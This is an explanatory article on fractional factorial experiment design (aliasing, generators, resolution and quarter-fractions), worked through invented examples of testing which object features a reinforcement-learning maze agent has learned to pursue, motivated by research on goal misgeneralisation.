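# Fractional factorial tests of what reinforcement-learning agents pursue: aliasing and resolution

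## What does a test that crosses features measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by strengthening whatever behaviour earns reward. An agent rewarded for reaching an object learns to reach it, but the reward does not determine which of the object's features attract it. One way to find out is a factorial experiment, in which the tester varies several features of the situation together and works out from the combined results how much each feature matters, and whether it matters more when another is present. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued for such experiments in 1926, for use in agricultural field trials. Because the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added, testers often run only a chosen part of them, which is called a fractional factorial experiment.

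Suppose an agent is trained in mazes that each have exactly one yellow line, always in the top right corner, and is rewarded for reaching it. By the end of training, it gets there almost every time. It may be pursuing yellow things, lines, the corner, objects that stand alone, or several of these together. All of these goals lead to the same moves in the training mazes and earn the same reward, so no amount of training data of this kind can show which of them the agent is pursuing.

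### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the course. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not later. They regard both as weak conditions that almost every real problem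 meets.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the system an imperfect proxy for what they want. The problem here is in the training environments, and it is a general one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation.

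The evidence so far is against relying on the type of network to predict which goal an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on objects of fixed colour and shape, and found that shape usually influences generalisation more strongly than colour. Yet their agent trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red objects and only a weak preference for diamonds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran one training procedure 100 times and found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. A tester therefore has to examine the trained agent itself, and the result may not hold for another agent from the same procedure.

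### Environments that separate candidate goals

To separate two goals, the tester needs an environment in which they require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such environments for a true goal, which the designer intends, and a proxy goal, which the agent might have learned instead. An environment is distinguishing if some policy (rule for acting) that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the true goal. Otherwise, it is non-distinguishing. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" require the same behaviour when the cheese is in the top left corner, but they usually conflict when it is elsewhere.

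Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each such maze a "level", as in a video game. But in experimental design, a level is a value that a feature takes, which is the sense relevant to a factorial test.

A few training environments that distinguish the two goals do not always remove the ambiguity. With a standard training method, the mouse kept heading for the corner until around 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a second environment, where the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. So there is still reason to test an agent whose training included a few exceptions.

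Whether an environment is distinguishing depends on which goals are being compared. If testers make the yellow line red and leave everything else as it was in training, an agent that wants yellow things should lose interest, and one that wants lines should not. But an agent that wants lines and an agent that wants the corner will both still go to the red line in the corner, so this change separates colour from shape but not shape from position. No single change of this kind distinguishes all the candidate goals, so testers cross the features, combining each value of one with each value of the others.

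### Features, levels, runs and the response

A feature, which statistics textbooks call a factor, is a property of the test environment that the tester sets. In the example there are four, labelled with letters: A is colour, B is shape, C is position and D is count. Each takes two levels. The level + is the value seen in training, and − is a changed value:

| Feature | Level + (as in training) | Level − (changed) |
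|---|---|---|
| A, colour | yellow | red |
| B, shape | line | gem |
| C, position | top right corner | elsewhere |
| D, count | one object | three copies |

A run is one combination of levels, such as a single red line in the corner. The run with every feature at + is the training combination. Each run covers many episodes, each in a new maze, because an agent's route varies with the layout.

The response for each run is the share of episodes in which the agent goes to the object. Published tests use similar counts. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 1,000 mazes.

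This number is noisy. With 100 episodes and a true rate of one half, its standard error is 5 percentage points. An agent can also step on an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object into their small mazes, and an agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on it about 20% of the time. A response of 0.20 in such a maze could therefore mean that the agent has no interest in the object.

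### A worked example with colour and shape

Suppose the tester holds position and count at their training levels and varies only colour and shape, which makes four runs. The responses below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Column AB is the product of the signs in columns A and B, with + read as +1 and − as −1.

| Object | A (colour) | B (shape) | AB | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow line | + | + | + | 0.90 |
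| yellow gem | + | − | − | 0.50 |
| red line | − | + | − | 0.30 |
| red gem | − | − | + | 0.10 |

The main effect of a feature is the change in the response when that feature goes from − to +, averaged over the levels of the others. For colour it is the average of the two yellow runs minus the average of the two red ones:

(0.90 + 0.50)/2 − (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50

For shape it is the average of the two runs with lines minus the average of the two with gems:

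(0.90 + 0.30)/2 − (0.50 + 0.10)/2 = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

Colour and shape both matter to this agent, but colour matters more. Each calculation uses all four responses, grouped in a different way. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* gives this reuse of observations as one reason factorial experiments are efficient.

The two-way interaction measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. Changing the object from red to yellow raises the response by 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 for a line and by 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 for a gem. The main effect of colour is the average of these two gains, 0.50, and the interaction effect is half their difference, (0.60 − 0.40)/2 = 0.10. Starting from shape gives the same interaction, since changing a gem to a line adds 0.40 if the object is yellow and 0.20 if it is red. If colour had the same effect on both shapes, the interaction would be zero,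 and the combined effect of colour and shape would be the sum of their separate effects.

A main effect is an average over the levels of the other factors, so it can hide large differences between those levels. *Completely randomized designs*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with illustrative data from eight runs on three factors. The first factor has an effect of +23 when the third factor is at its low level and −6 when the third factor is at its high level. The first factor's main effect, 8.5, is the correct average of the two but does not describe its effect at either level.

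### Coefficients, and how they relate to textbook effects

The same information fits into one equation, in which A and B stand for +1 or −1:

response = b₀ + b_A·A + b_B·B + b_AB·AB

The weights are the coefficients. To find one, multiply each response by the sign in the matching column, add up, and divide by the number of runs:

- b₀ = (0.90 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10)/4 = 0.45
- b_A = (0.90 + 0.50 − 0.30 − 0.10)/4 = 0.25
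- b_B = (0.90 − 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.10)/4 = 0.15
- b_AB = (0.90 − 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.10)/4 = 0.05

The equation then reproduces every response exactly. For the red line, A is −1, B is +1 and AB is −1, so the sum is 0.45 − 0.25 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.30.

Each coefficient other than b₀ is half of what textbooks call the effect. The coefficient is 0.25 and the effect 0.50 for colour, 0.15 and 0.30 for shape, and 0.05 and 0.10 for the interaction. They differ because an effect compares + with −, which are coded as +1 and −1 and so are two units apart, while a coefficient gives the change per unit. Lecture notes in Purdue University's *2k Factorial Design* give the same relation for a regression on ±1 columns. It is worth checking which quantity a published result reports, since the two are easy to confuse.

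The ±1 coding also makes the columns A, B and AB orthogonal, which means that if you multiply any two of them entry by entry, the products sum to zero. As NIST explains, this removes the correlation between the estimates of main effects and interactions, so a large effect of colour cannot distort the estimate for shape. The property holds for every full crossing of two-level features.

### The full crossing of four features

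With position and count included again, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 runs. The last three columns of the table show the behaviour of three ideal agents, one that pursues yellow things, one that pursues lines, and one that pursues only yellow lines.

| Run | A | B | C | D | Wants yellow | Wants lines | Wants yellow lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training combination) | + | + | + | + | goes | goes | goes |
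| 2 | − | + | + | + | – | goes | – |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | goes | – | – |
| 4 | − | − | + | + | – | – | – |
| 5 | + | + | − | + | goes | goes | goes |
| 6 | − | + | − | + | – | goes | – |
| 7 | + | − | − | + | goes | – | – |
| 8 | − | − | − | + | – | – | – |
| 9 | + | + | + | − | goes | goes | goes |
| 10 | − | + | + | − | – | goes | – |
| 11 | + | − | + | − | goes | – | – |
| 12 | − | − | + | − | – | – | – |
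| 13 | + | + | − | − | goes | goes | goes |
| 14 | − | + | − | − | – | goes | – |
| 15 | + | − | − | − | goes | – | – |
| 16 | − | − | − | − | – | – | – |

Sixteen responses determine sixteen coefficients: one for the overall mean, four for main effects, six for two-way interactions, four for three-way interactions and one for the four-way interaction. A three-way interaction means that the interaction of two features depends on a third.

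The third ideal agent has a conjunctive goal, which drives behaviour only when two or more features are all present. This agent is indifferent to red lines and to yellow gems, because its goal requires an object to be both yellow and a line. An agent that likes yellow somewhat and lines somewhat would instead show moderate interest in each. In the table, the agent with the conjunctive goal goes to the object in 4 of 16 runs. If its goal required all four features, it would go to the object only in the training combination.

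### The temptation to run less

Every added feature doubles the number of runs:

| Features | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the full crossing | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 |

Each run takes episodes, so testers look for a shorter test. The obvious way to shorten it is to change one feature at a time, with one run of the training combination and four more that each change a single feature. This takes 5 runs instead of 16, and each comparison is easy to interpret.

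In the invented data, turning the yellow line red lowers the response by 0.60, and turning the line into a gem lowers it by 0.40. Neither figure is a main effect, since each includes a share of the interaction. If the two losses added up, the response to a red gem would be 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.40 = −0.10, which is impossible for a share of episodes. The actual response was 0.10.

In a worse case, an agent goes to anything that is yellow or a line, with a response of 0.90 if either feature is present and 0.10 if neither is. Starting from a yellow line, changing only the colour or only the shape has no effect, so a tester who changed one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent responds to neither. The tester would discover the mistake only by changing both features in the same run, which lowers the response to 0.10.

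One-at-a-time testing also gives less precise estimates for the same number of episodes. With 1,600 episodes, the full crossing has 16 runs of 100 episodes each, and every main effect compares 800 episodes with the other 800. The one-at-a-time test has five runs of 320 episodes each, and every comparison is between two of those runs. If responses are near one half, the standard error of each difference is about 2.5 percentage points for the crossing and 4 for the one-at-a-time test.

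The other way to reduce the number of runs is to keep the crossing but test only a fraction of the combinations. NIST recommends this, or a related type of reduced design, for five or more factors. It is attractive because experimenters commonly expect interactions of three or more features to be small, and with seven features these interactions account for 99 of the 128 coefficients. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* tested six on/off modifications to an audit report and cut 64 combinations to 32 on the assumption that interactions of four or more features were negligible.

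It is much less clear whether that kind of assumption suits an agent that may have a conjunctive goal, because in such a goal the features matter together. Testing only half of the combinations of colour, shape, position and count also loses information, whichever half the tester runs, because eight responses are not enough to work out sixteen separate coefficients.

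## How does a half-fraction mix main effects with two-way interactions?

The loss is easiest to see with three features, where half of the full crossing is only four runs. Suppose an agent pursues "colour and shape". It goes to the object in 90% of episodes when the object is both yellow and a line, and in 10% of episodes otherwise. Position plays no part. The tester, who knows none of this, keeps count at its training level and runs four of the eight combinations of colour, shape and position:

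| Object | A (colour) | B (shape) | C (position) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow line in the corner | + | + | + | 0.90 |
| yellow gem elsewhere | + | − | − | 0.10 |
| red line elsewhere | − | + | − | 0.10 |
| red gem in the corner | − | − | + | 0.10 |

These look like well-chosen runs. Each feature is at + twice and at − twice, and any two features appear together in all four combinations of levels. The usual arithmetic gives these coefficients:

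- b_A = (0.90 + 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.10)/4 = 0.20
- b_B = (0.90 − 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10)/4 = 0.20
- b_C = (0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.20

The agent ignores position, but a tester who relied only on these numbers would conclude that position matters to the agent as much as colour and shape do.

The error comes from the choice of runs. Multiplying the signs in the colour and shape columns row by row gives +, −, −, +, which is the same as the position column, C. The sum that the tester uses to estimate the effect of position therefore also includes the interaction between colour and shape. That interaction is large for this agent, because yellow attracts the agent only when the object is a line, and all of it ends up in the estimate for position.

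### What four responses can determine

With all eight combinations, the equation for the response has eight coefficients:

response = b₀ + b_A·A + b_B·B + b_C·C + b_AB·AB + b_AC·AC + b_BC·BC + b_ABC·ABC

In the four runs above, AB always equals C, AC always equals B, BC always equals A, and ABC is always +1. Substituting these into the equation leaves

response = (b₀ + b_ABC) + (b_A + b_BC)·A + (b_B + b_AC)·B + (b_C + b_AB)·C

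The four responses therefore determine only four sums of coefficients, and no calculation can separate the coefficients within a sum. For this agent the true values are b₀ = 0.30 and b_A = b_B = b_AB = 0.20, with every other coefficient at zero. The estimates for colour and shape are correct only because b_BC and b_AC are zero. The estimate for position is b_C + b_AB = 0 + 0.20 = 0.20, although position has no main effect.

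NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* likewise explains that in a three-factor design, the number experimenters compute for the third factor is that factor's coefficient plus the coefficient of the interaction between the other two. Experimenters who use the design have to assume that the interaction is small in comparison, but here it is as large as either of the real main effects.

An agent would also produce the same four responses if it wanted yellow objects in the corner whatever their shape, lines in the corner whatever their color, or only yellow lines in the corner. Three equal main effects with no interactions would fit too, but the response to a red gem elsewhere would then be 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.30, which is impossible for a share of episodes. So the tester can rule out a purely additive agent but cannot tell which features the agent combines.

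### Generators, words and alias sets

Testers can work out these mixtures before running the experiment. The method goes back to David Finney, whose 1945 paper *The Fractional Replication of Factorial Arrangements* introduced fractional designs and brought the word "alias" into statistics. Finney developed fractional replication during the war at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' obituary, *David John Finney*. Yates (1946) mentions half-replicate designs among the more recent developments in field experiments in *Statistics Department*, a report on Rothamsted's work from 1939 to 1945.

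To build a half-fraction, the tester lists every combination of levels for all the features except one, then sets the level of the remaining feature by a rule called the generator. In the example, the generator is C = AB, meaning that position (C) takes the sign of colour (A) times shape (B).

The rest is multiplication of columns. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, which statisticians write as I, so A² = B² = C² = I. Multiplying a column by I leaves it unchanged. Multiply both sides of C = AB by C, and the left side becomes C² = I:

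I = ABC

The defining relation, I = ABC, means that the product ABC is +1 in every run of the half-fraction. A product that appears in the defining relation is called a word, so ABC is a three-letter word.

To find what shares a column with a given effect, multiply the defining relation by that effect and cancel the squares:

- A × ABC = A²BC = BC, so A = BC
- B × ABC = AB²C = AC, so B = AC
- C × ABC = ABC² = AB, so C = AB

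A = BC means that the columns for A and BC are identical in these runs, not that the main effect of colour and the interaction of shape with position are the same size.

Effects with identical columns are aliases, and together they form an alias set. The half defined by I = ABC has four alias sets: A with BC, B with AC, C with AB, and the overall mean with ABC. The three-way interaction cannot be estimated because its column never changes sign. Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, derive the same sets for the same four runs. They note that the tester can start with any two features, since C = AB, B = AC and A = BC all give the same half.

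An estimate from an alias set is hard to interpret if more than one effect in the set could be non-zero. *Fractional Factorials*, a chapter by the statistician Rosemary Bailey, explains that a large estimate may come from one large effect or from two smaller ones with the same sign, and that an estimate of zero may mean that both effects are absent or that they have the same size and opposite signs.

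Cancellation of this kind could hide a real interest in position. Suppose another agent goes to the object in 60% of episodes if it is yellow or a line, and in 20% if it is neither. Add 10 percentage points if the object is in the corner and subtract 10 if it is elsewhere. In the order of the table above, the four responses are 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30, and the estimate for position is

(0.70 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.30)/4 = 0

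The true coefficient of position is +0.10, so moving the object changes the response by 20 percentage points. The estimate is zero because it adds this coefficient to that of the interaction between colour and shape, which is −0.10.

### Sums in one half, differences in the other

The four combinations the tester left out also form a half-fraction. In these runs, the sign of position is opposite to the product of colour and shape, so C = −AB and the defining relation is I = −ABC. The half with I = ABC is the principal half because it contains the training combination, and the half with I = −ABC is the complementary half.

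The alias sets are the same, but in the complementary half each estimate is a difference. The agent that pursues "colour and shape" goes to the yellow line elsewhere in 90% of episodes, and to the yellow gem in the corner, the red line in the corner and the red gem elsewhere in 10% each. The two halves then compare as follows:

| Estimate labelled | Principal half (I = ABC) | Value | Complementary half (I = −ABC) | Value |
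|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, colour | b_A + b_BC | 0.20 | b_A − b_BC | 0.20 |
| B, shape | b_B + b_AC | 0.20 | b_B − b_AC | 0.20 |
| C, position | b_C + b_AB | 0.20 | b_C − b_AB | −0.20 |

A tester who ran only the complementary half would conclude that the agent avoids the corner, which is just as wrong. With both halves, the average of the two position estimates is b_C = 0, and half their difference is b_AB = 0.20. The full crossing of eight runs would have given the same values.

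Pashley and Bind consider a crossing of three factors in which one of the eight combinations has no data. The experimenter can use a half-fraction that avoids the gap, but this leaves three of the seven runs unused. Alternatively, to estimate the first factor's main effect, the experimenter can drop only the run that differs from the missing run in that factor alone, and average over the three remaining pairs. This estimate contains a third of each of three interactions, which is called partial aliasing. Which option is better depends on what the experimenter knows about the interactions. For the agent above, if the missing run were the yellow line elsewhere, averaging over three pairs would give a colour coefficient of 0.13 instead of 0.20.

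### Four features: I = ABC or I = ABCD

Including count gives sixteen combinations, so a half-fraction has eight runs. The tester can still use the generator C = AB, running each of the four combinations above once with a single object and once with three copies. The defining relation is again I = ABC. Alternatively, the tester can run every combination of colour, shape and position and set count by the rule D = ABC. Multiplying both sides by D gives the defining relation I = ABCD.

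Both tests take eight runs and include the training combination. The table lists each test's alias sets, except the one that contains the mean, along with the estimates the test would produce for the agent that pursues "colour and shape".

| Alias set, I = ABC | Estimate | Alias set, I = ABCD | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = BC | 0.20 | A = BCD | 0.20 |
| B = AC | 0.20 | B = ACD | 0.20 |
| C = AB | 0.20 | C = ABD | 0 |
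| D = ABCD | 0 | D = ABC | 0 |
| AD = BCD | 0 | AB = CD | 0.20 |
| BD = ACD | 0 | AC = BD | 0 |
| CD = ABD | 0 | AD = BC | 0 |

The false effect of position remains with I = ABC. It disappears with I = ABCD because position then shares its column with the three-way interaction ABD, which is zero for this agent.

The two tests share half of their runs. With a single object, both use the same four combinations of colour, shape and position. With three copies, the I = ABC test repeats those four, while the I = ABCD test uses the other four and so covers all eight combinations once each. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, point out that if only three of the four variables have any effect, a half-fraction like this is a full crossing of those three, whichever they are.

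The last three sets in the I = ABCD column still pair one two-way interaction with another, so the 0.20 for AB = CD could come from the interaction between colour and shape or the one between position and count. A tester would probably choose colour and shape, because both have main effects and position and count have none. *Fractional Factorials* uses this kind of argument in an experiment on a chromatograph, an instrument that separates chemical mixtures. One sizeable estimate there could have come from either of two interactions. Neither factor in one of the pairs seemed to have a main effect, so Bailey considers it "fairly safe" to attribute the estimate to the other pair. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that interactions tend to involve factors with main effects, and the runs do not test that assumption.

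Box and Hunter recommend building a half-fraction on the longest word available, reasoning that interactions are less likely to occur the more variables they involve. (The length of the shortest word in the defining relation is the design's resolution, so it is III for I = ABC and IV for I = ABCD.) However, the course notes *Fractional factorial designs* describe a five-factor experiment on the manufacture of springs whose half-fraction used I = BCDE instead of I = ABCDE. The notes suggest that the shorter word could make sense if the experimenter expected factor A and its interactions to be important, since the two-way interactions involving A are then aliased only with four-way interactions. Similarly, the I = ABC test aliases the main effect of count with a higher-order interaction than it does the main effects of the other features, because count does not appear in the word.

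Neither half of a four-feature crossing separates all the main effects and two-way interactions from one another. In a follow-up article, *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946), Finney concluded that aliasing prevents fractional designs from being much use with fewer than five factors. With five or more, the experimenter can choose a fraction in which main effects and two-way interactions are aliased only with higher interactions. A tester who only wants to know which features matter at all could accept a less strict standard. But a tester who suspects a conjunctive goal needs to know which features interact, and a half-fraction of four features can't guarantee that.

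Box and Hunter give a numerical example that shows how differently main effects and interactions can fare. They analyse both halves of a crossing of four variables, with I = 1234 and I = −1234. The estimated effect of variable 1 is 5.4 in one half and 5.8 in the other, so either half alone would have served. The estimate labelled as the interaction of variables 1 and 2 is −1.6 in one half and 0.8 in the other. Combining the halves gives −0.4 for that interaction and −1.2 for the interaction of variables 3 and 4. In the half with I = 1234, then, three quarters of the estimate came from the other pair of variables. (These figures are effects, not coefficients.)

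### Why more episodes do not help

Running more episodes would not help a tester who doubts the result for position, because the false effect is not due to chance.

Take the eight runs with I = ABC and give each 100 episodes, for a total of N = 800. In each episode the agent either goes to the object or does not, so with a response of 0.90 or 0.10 the variance of a single episode is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Box and Hunter give the variance of an estimated effect as 4σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of one observation. A coefficient is half an effect, so its variance is σ²/N, and its standard error is

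√(0.09/800) ≈ 0.011

The estimate for position will therefore usually fall between 0.18 and 0.22. The true value is zero, about 19 standard errors away, so any ordinary significance test would report a definite effect of position. With 10,000 episodes per run, the standard error falls to about 0.001, which makes the tester more confident in the estimate even though it stays near 0.20 and is still wrong.

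The error is a bias, which means that it is present in the average result over many repetitions of the test. *Fractional factorial designs* gives a general formula for it. Suppose the tester fits an equation with some of the columns, X₁, and leaves out others, X₂, whose true coefficients are β₂. If β₁ holds the true coefficients of the columns in the equation, then the average value of their estimates is

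β₁ + Mβ₂, where M = (X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹X₁ᵀX₂

Each entry of the alias matrix M gives the share of a left-out coefficient that ends up in one of the estimates. In this test, the entry that links position to the colour-shape interaction is the sum of the products of their signs over all observations, divided by the number of observations. This is 8/8 = 1 with one episode per run and 800/800 = 1 with 100. Repeating the runs multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, so the estimate for position still includes all of b_AB.

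The tester can change that entry only by running new combinations. If the tester spread the same 800 episodes over all sixteen combinations, 50 in each, the products of the signs would sum to zero and the bias would vanish. The standard error would still be 0.011, because it depends on the total number of episodes.

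## What do resolutions III, IV and V guarantee, and what can a quarter-fraction reach?

A tester who cannot run every combination can still choose which effects will share a column. Resolution summarises that choice in a single number. Box and Hunter introduced the term in 1961 and defined a fraction as having resolution R when no effect involving p features shares a column with another effect involving fewer than R − p features. A main effect has p = 1 and a two-way interaction has p = 2.

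This agrees with the definition by word length. Two effects are aliases when their product is a word in the defining relation. Multiplying an effect with p letters by one with q letters gives at most p + q letters, and fewer if they share letters, because shared letters cancel. So if the shortest word has R letters, two effects can be aliases only when p + q is at least R. This limit is exact, because splitting the shortest word in two always gives a pair of aliases. For example, if the shortest word is ABCD, A is aliased with BCD, and AB with CD.

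| Resolution | A main effect may share its column with | A two-way interaction may share its column with |
|---|---|---|
| III | two-way interactions and higher | main effects, other two-way interactions and higher |
| IV | three-way interactions and higher | other two-way interactions and higher |
| V | four-way interactions and higher | three-way interactions and higher |

A fraction that meets the condition for resolution V also meets those for IV and III, so its resolution is the largest R whose condition it meets. Beder and Diestelkamp (2015) prove in *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs* that, with a generalised measure of word length, the two definitions still agree for fractions that no set of generators can produce.

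### Half-fractions of three, four and five features

An effect is clean (textbooks often say "clear") if none of its aliases is a main effect or a two-way interaction. The four-run design with I = ABC has resolution III. Each main effect shares its column with a two-way interaction, so no effect is clean. This aliasing is why the agent that pursues "colour and shape" showed a false effect of position.

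Box and Hunter describe a factory where a resolution III test nearly led to the same mistake. A new plant was taking too long to filter its product, and the staff tested seven possible causes in eight runs. Three estimates stood out: −10.9 minutes for the water supply, −16.6 for the filtration temperature and −22.8 for the rate of adding caustic soda. Temperature shared its column with the interaction between water and caustic soda, among others, so the estimates did not have to mean three main effects, though that was the simplest reading. Eight more runs, with every level reversed, separated the main effect of temperature, which was −0.4, from the group of interactions, which came to −16.2. Filtration took 42.6 minutes on average with well water and slow addition, and between 65.4 and 78.0 minutes with any other combination of water supply and addition rate. Further trials that changed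 only those two factors also took about forty minutes, and the plant adopted the change.

The eight-run design with I = ABCD has resolution IV. None of the four main effects is aliased with a two-way interaction, but the six two-way interactions are aliased with each other in pairs, so none of them can be estimated separately.

Now add a fifth feature, E, for the size of the object, with + for the size seen in training and − for an object twice as large. The tester runs all sixteen combinations of the first four features and sets size by the rule E = ABCD, which gives I = ABCDE and resolution V:

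| Effect | Alias |
|---|---|
| colour (A) | shape × position × count × size (BCDE) |
| shape (B) | colour × position × count × size (ACDE) |
| position (C) | colour × shape × count × size (ABDE) |
| count (D) | colour × shape × position × size (ABCE) |
| size (E) | colour × shape × position × count (ABCD) |
| colour × shape (AB) | position × count × size (CDE) |
| colour × position (AC) | shape × count × size (BDE) |
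| colour × count (AD) | shape × position × size (BCE) |
| colour × size (AE) | shape × position × count (BCD) |
| shape × position (BC) | colour × count × size (ADE) |
| shape × count (BD) | colour × position × size (ACE) |
| shape × size (BE) | colour × position × count (ACD) |
| position × count (CD) | colour × shape × size (ABE) |
| position × size (CE) | colour × shape × count (ABD) |
| count × size (DE) | colour × shape × position (ABC) |
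| mean | all five features (ABCDE) |

Here all five main effects and all ten two-way interactions are clean. For the agent that pursues "colour and shape", the test would correctly give 0.20 for colour, shape and their interaction, and zero for the other twelve effects. But a clean estimate still includes interactions of three or more features. If an agent went only to yellow lines in the corner, the estimate for count × size would include the three-way interaction of the features it pursues, although neither count nor size matters to the agent.

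### Projection: a full crossing inside the fraction

A fraction of resolution R contains every combination of any R − 1 features, and these combinations appear equally often. Box and Hunter reason that every word has at least R letters, so each word includes at least one feature outside the chosen R − 1. If the tester ignores the outside features, no word restricts the chosen ones. Statisticians call this projection, because ignoring a feature is like flattening a cube onto one of its faces. Chen and Cheng call a design of resolution R an orthogonal array of strength R − 1.

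The four runs with I = ABC include every combination of levels for any two of the three features once. The eight runs with I = ABCD include every combination for any three features once and for any two features twice. The sixteen runs with I = ABCDE include every combination for any four features once.

Projection is most useful when there are many features and few of them matter. Box and Hunter analyse a resolution IV experiment with eight variables in sixteen runs. Variables 3, 5 and 8 could account for all the large estimates. If the other five variables are ignored, the sixteen runs form a full crossing of those three, with each combination run twice. The two results for each combination differed by at most 3.2, while all the results ranged from 59.6 to 82.9.

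A tester could use the same sixteen runs to find which three of eight features an agent responds to, whichever three they are. This requires that the other five have no effect, either alone or in interactions. Box and Hunter treat such results as suggestive and in need of confirmation, since other explanations are easy to construct from higher-order interactions.

### Quarter-fractions and their ceiling

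With six or more features, even a half-fraction uses many runs to estimate effects that few experimenters expect to be large. With six features, the 32 runs give estimates of the mean, six main effects and fifteen two-way interactions. The other ten estimates contain only three-way interactions. Box and Hunter therefore move on to smaller fractions.

To build a quarter-fraction, the tester runs every combination of all but two features and uses generators to set those two. Each generator gives one word. If two words are +1 in every run, their product is too, so the defining relation has three words. Changing the sign of one or both generators gives the other three quarters. The quarter in which both signs are positive contains the training combination.

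The third word limits the resolution. A letter that appears in both generating words cancels in their product, and a letter that appears in only one of them survives. Either way, every letter in use appears in exactly two of the three words. With k features, the three lengths therefore add up to at most 2k, and the shortest word cannot be longer than the average, 2k/3. Resolution is a whole number, so the ceiling is 2k/3 rounded down:

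| Features (k) | Runs | 2k/3 | Highest resolution | Word lengths that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.7 | II | 2, 3, 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3.3 | III | 3, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 4.0 | IV | 4, 4, 4 |
| 7 | 32 | 4.7 | IV | 4, 5, 5 |
| 8 | 64 | 5.3 | V | 5, 5, 6 |
| 9 | 128 | 6.0 | VI | 6, 6, 6 |

The design tables in the textbook chapter *Fractional Factorial Experiments at Two Levels* include a quarter-fraction with the highest possible resolution for each number of features from five to nine.

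For four features, the highest resolution a quarter-fraction can reach is too low to be useful. For example, the generators C = AB and D = AB give I = ABC = ABD = CD. Position and count then have the same column, so the tester always places a single object in the corner and three copies elsewhere. If the agent prefers the runs with the single object in the corner, the tester cannot tell from the data whether the corner or the single object attracts it. Other generators do not solve the problem, because the shortest word still has at most two letters. Either two features always change together (or always in opposite directions), or one feature never changes.

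David Rocke's lecture *Fractional factorial designs* shows more directly why five features in eight runs cannot reach resolution IV. Any two different four-letter words drawn from five letters share three letters, so their product has only two letters. Pairing the five-letter word with a four-letter one is worse, because the product is a single letter.

The ceiling also rules out resolution V for a quarter-fraction of seven features, even though its 32 runs outnumber the 29 quantities to be estimated (one mean, seven main effects and 21 two-way interactions). Resolution V would need three words of at least five letters each, or 15 letters, and seven features each used twice supply only 14.

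### Five features in eight runs

Suppose the tester wants to study colour, shape, position, count and size in eight runs and chooses D = AB and E = AC. The words are ABD and ACE, and their product is BCDE, so

I = ABD = ACE = BCDE

The table lists the runs, with the responses of the agent that pursues "colour and shape".

| A (colour) | B (shape) | C (position) | D = AB (count) | E = AC (size) | Response |
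|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | 0.90 |
| − | + | + | − | − | 0.10 |
| + | − | + | − | + | 0.10 |
| − | − | + | + | − | 0.10 |
| + | + | − | + | − | 0.90 |
| − | + | − | − | + | 0.10 |
| + | − | − | − | − | 0.10 |
| − | − | − | + | + | 0.10 |

Multiplying each effect by all three words gives four members in every alias set:

| Alias set | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A = BD = CE = ABCDE | 0.20 |
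| B = AD = CDE = ABCE | 0.20 |
| C = AE = BDE = ABCD | 0 |
| D = AB = BCE = ACDE | 0.20 |
| E = AC = BCD = ABDE | 0 |
| BC = DE = ACD = ABE | 0 |
| BE = CD = ABC = ADE | 0 |

The mean shares its column with the three words. Position is now correctly estimated as zero, but count has a false effect of 0.20 because the tester used the colour-shape interaction column to set count. No main effect or two-way interaction is clean.

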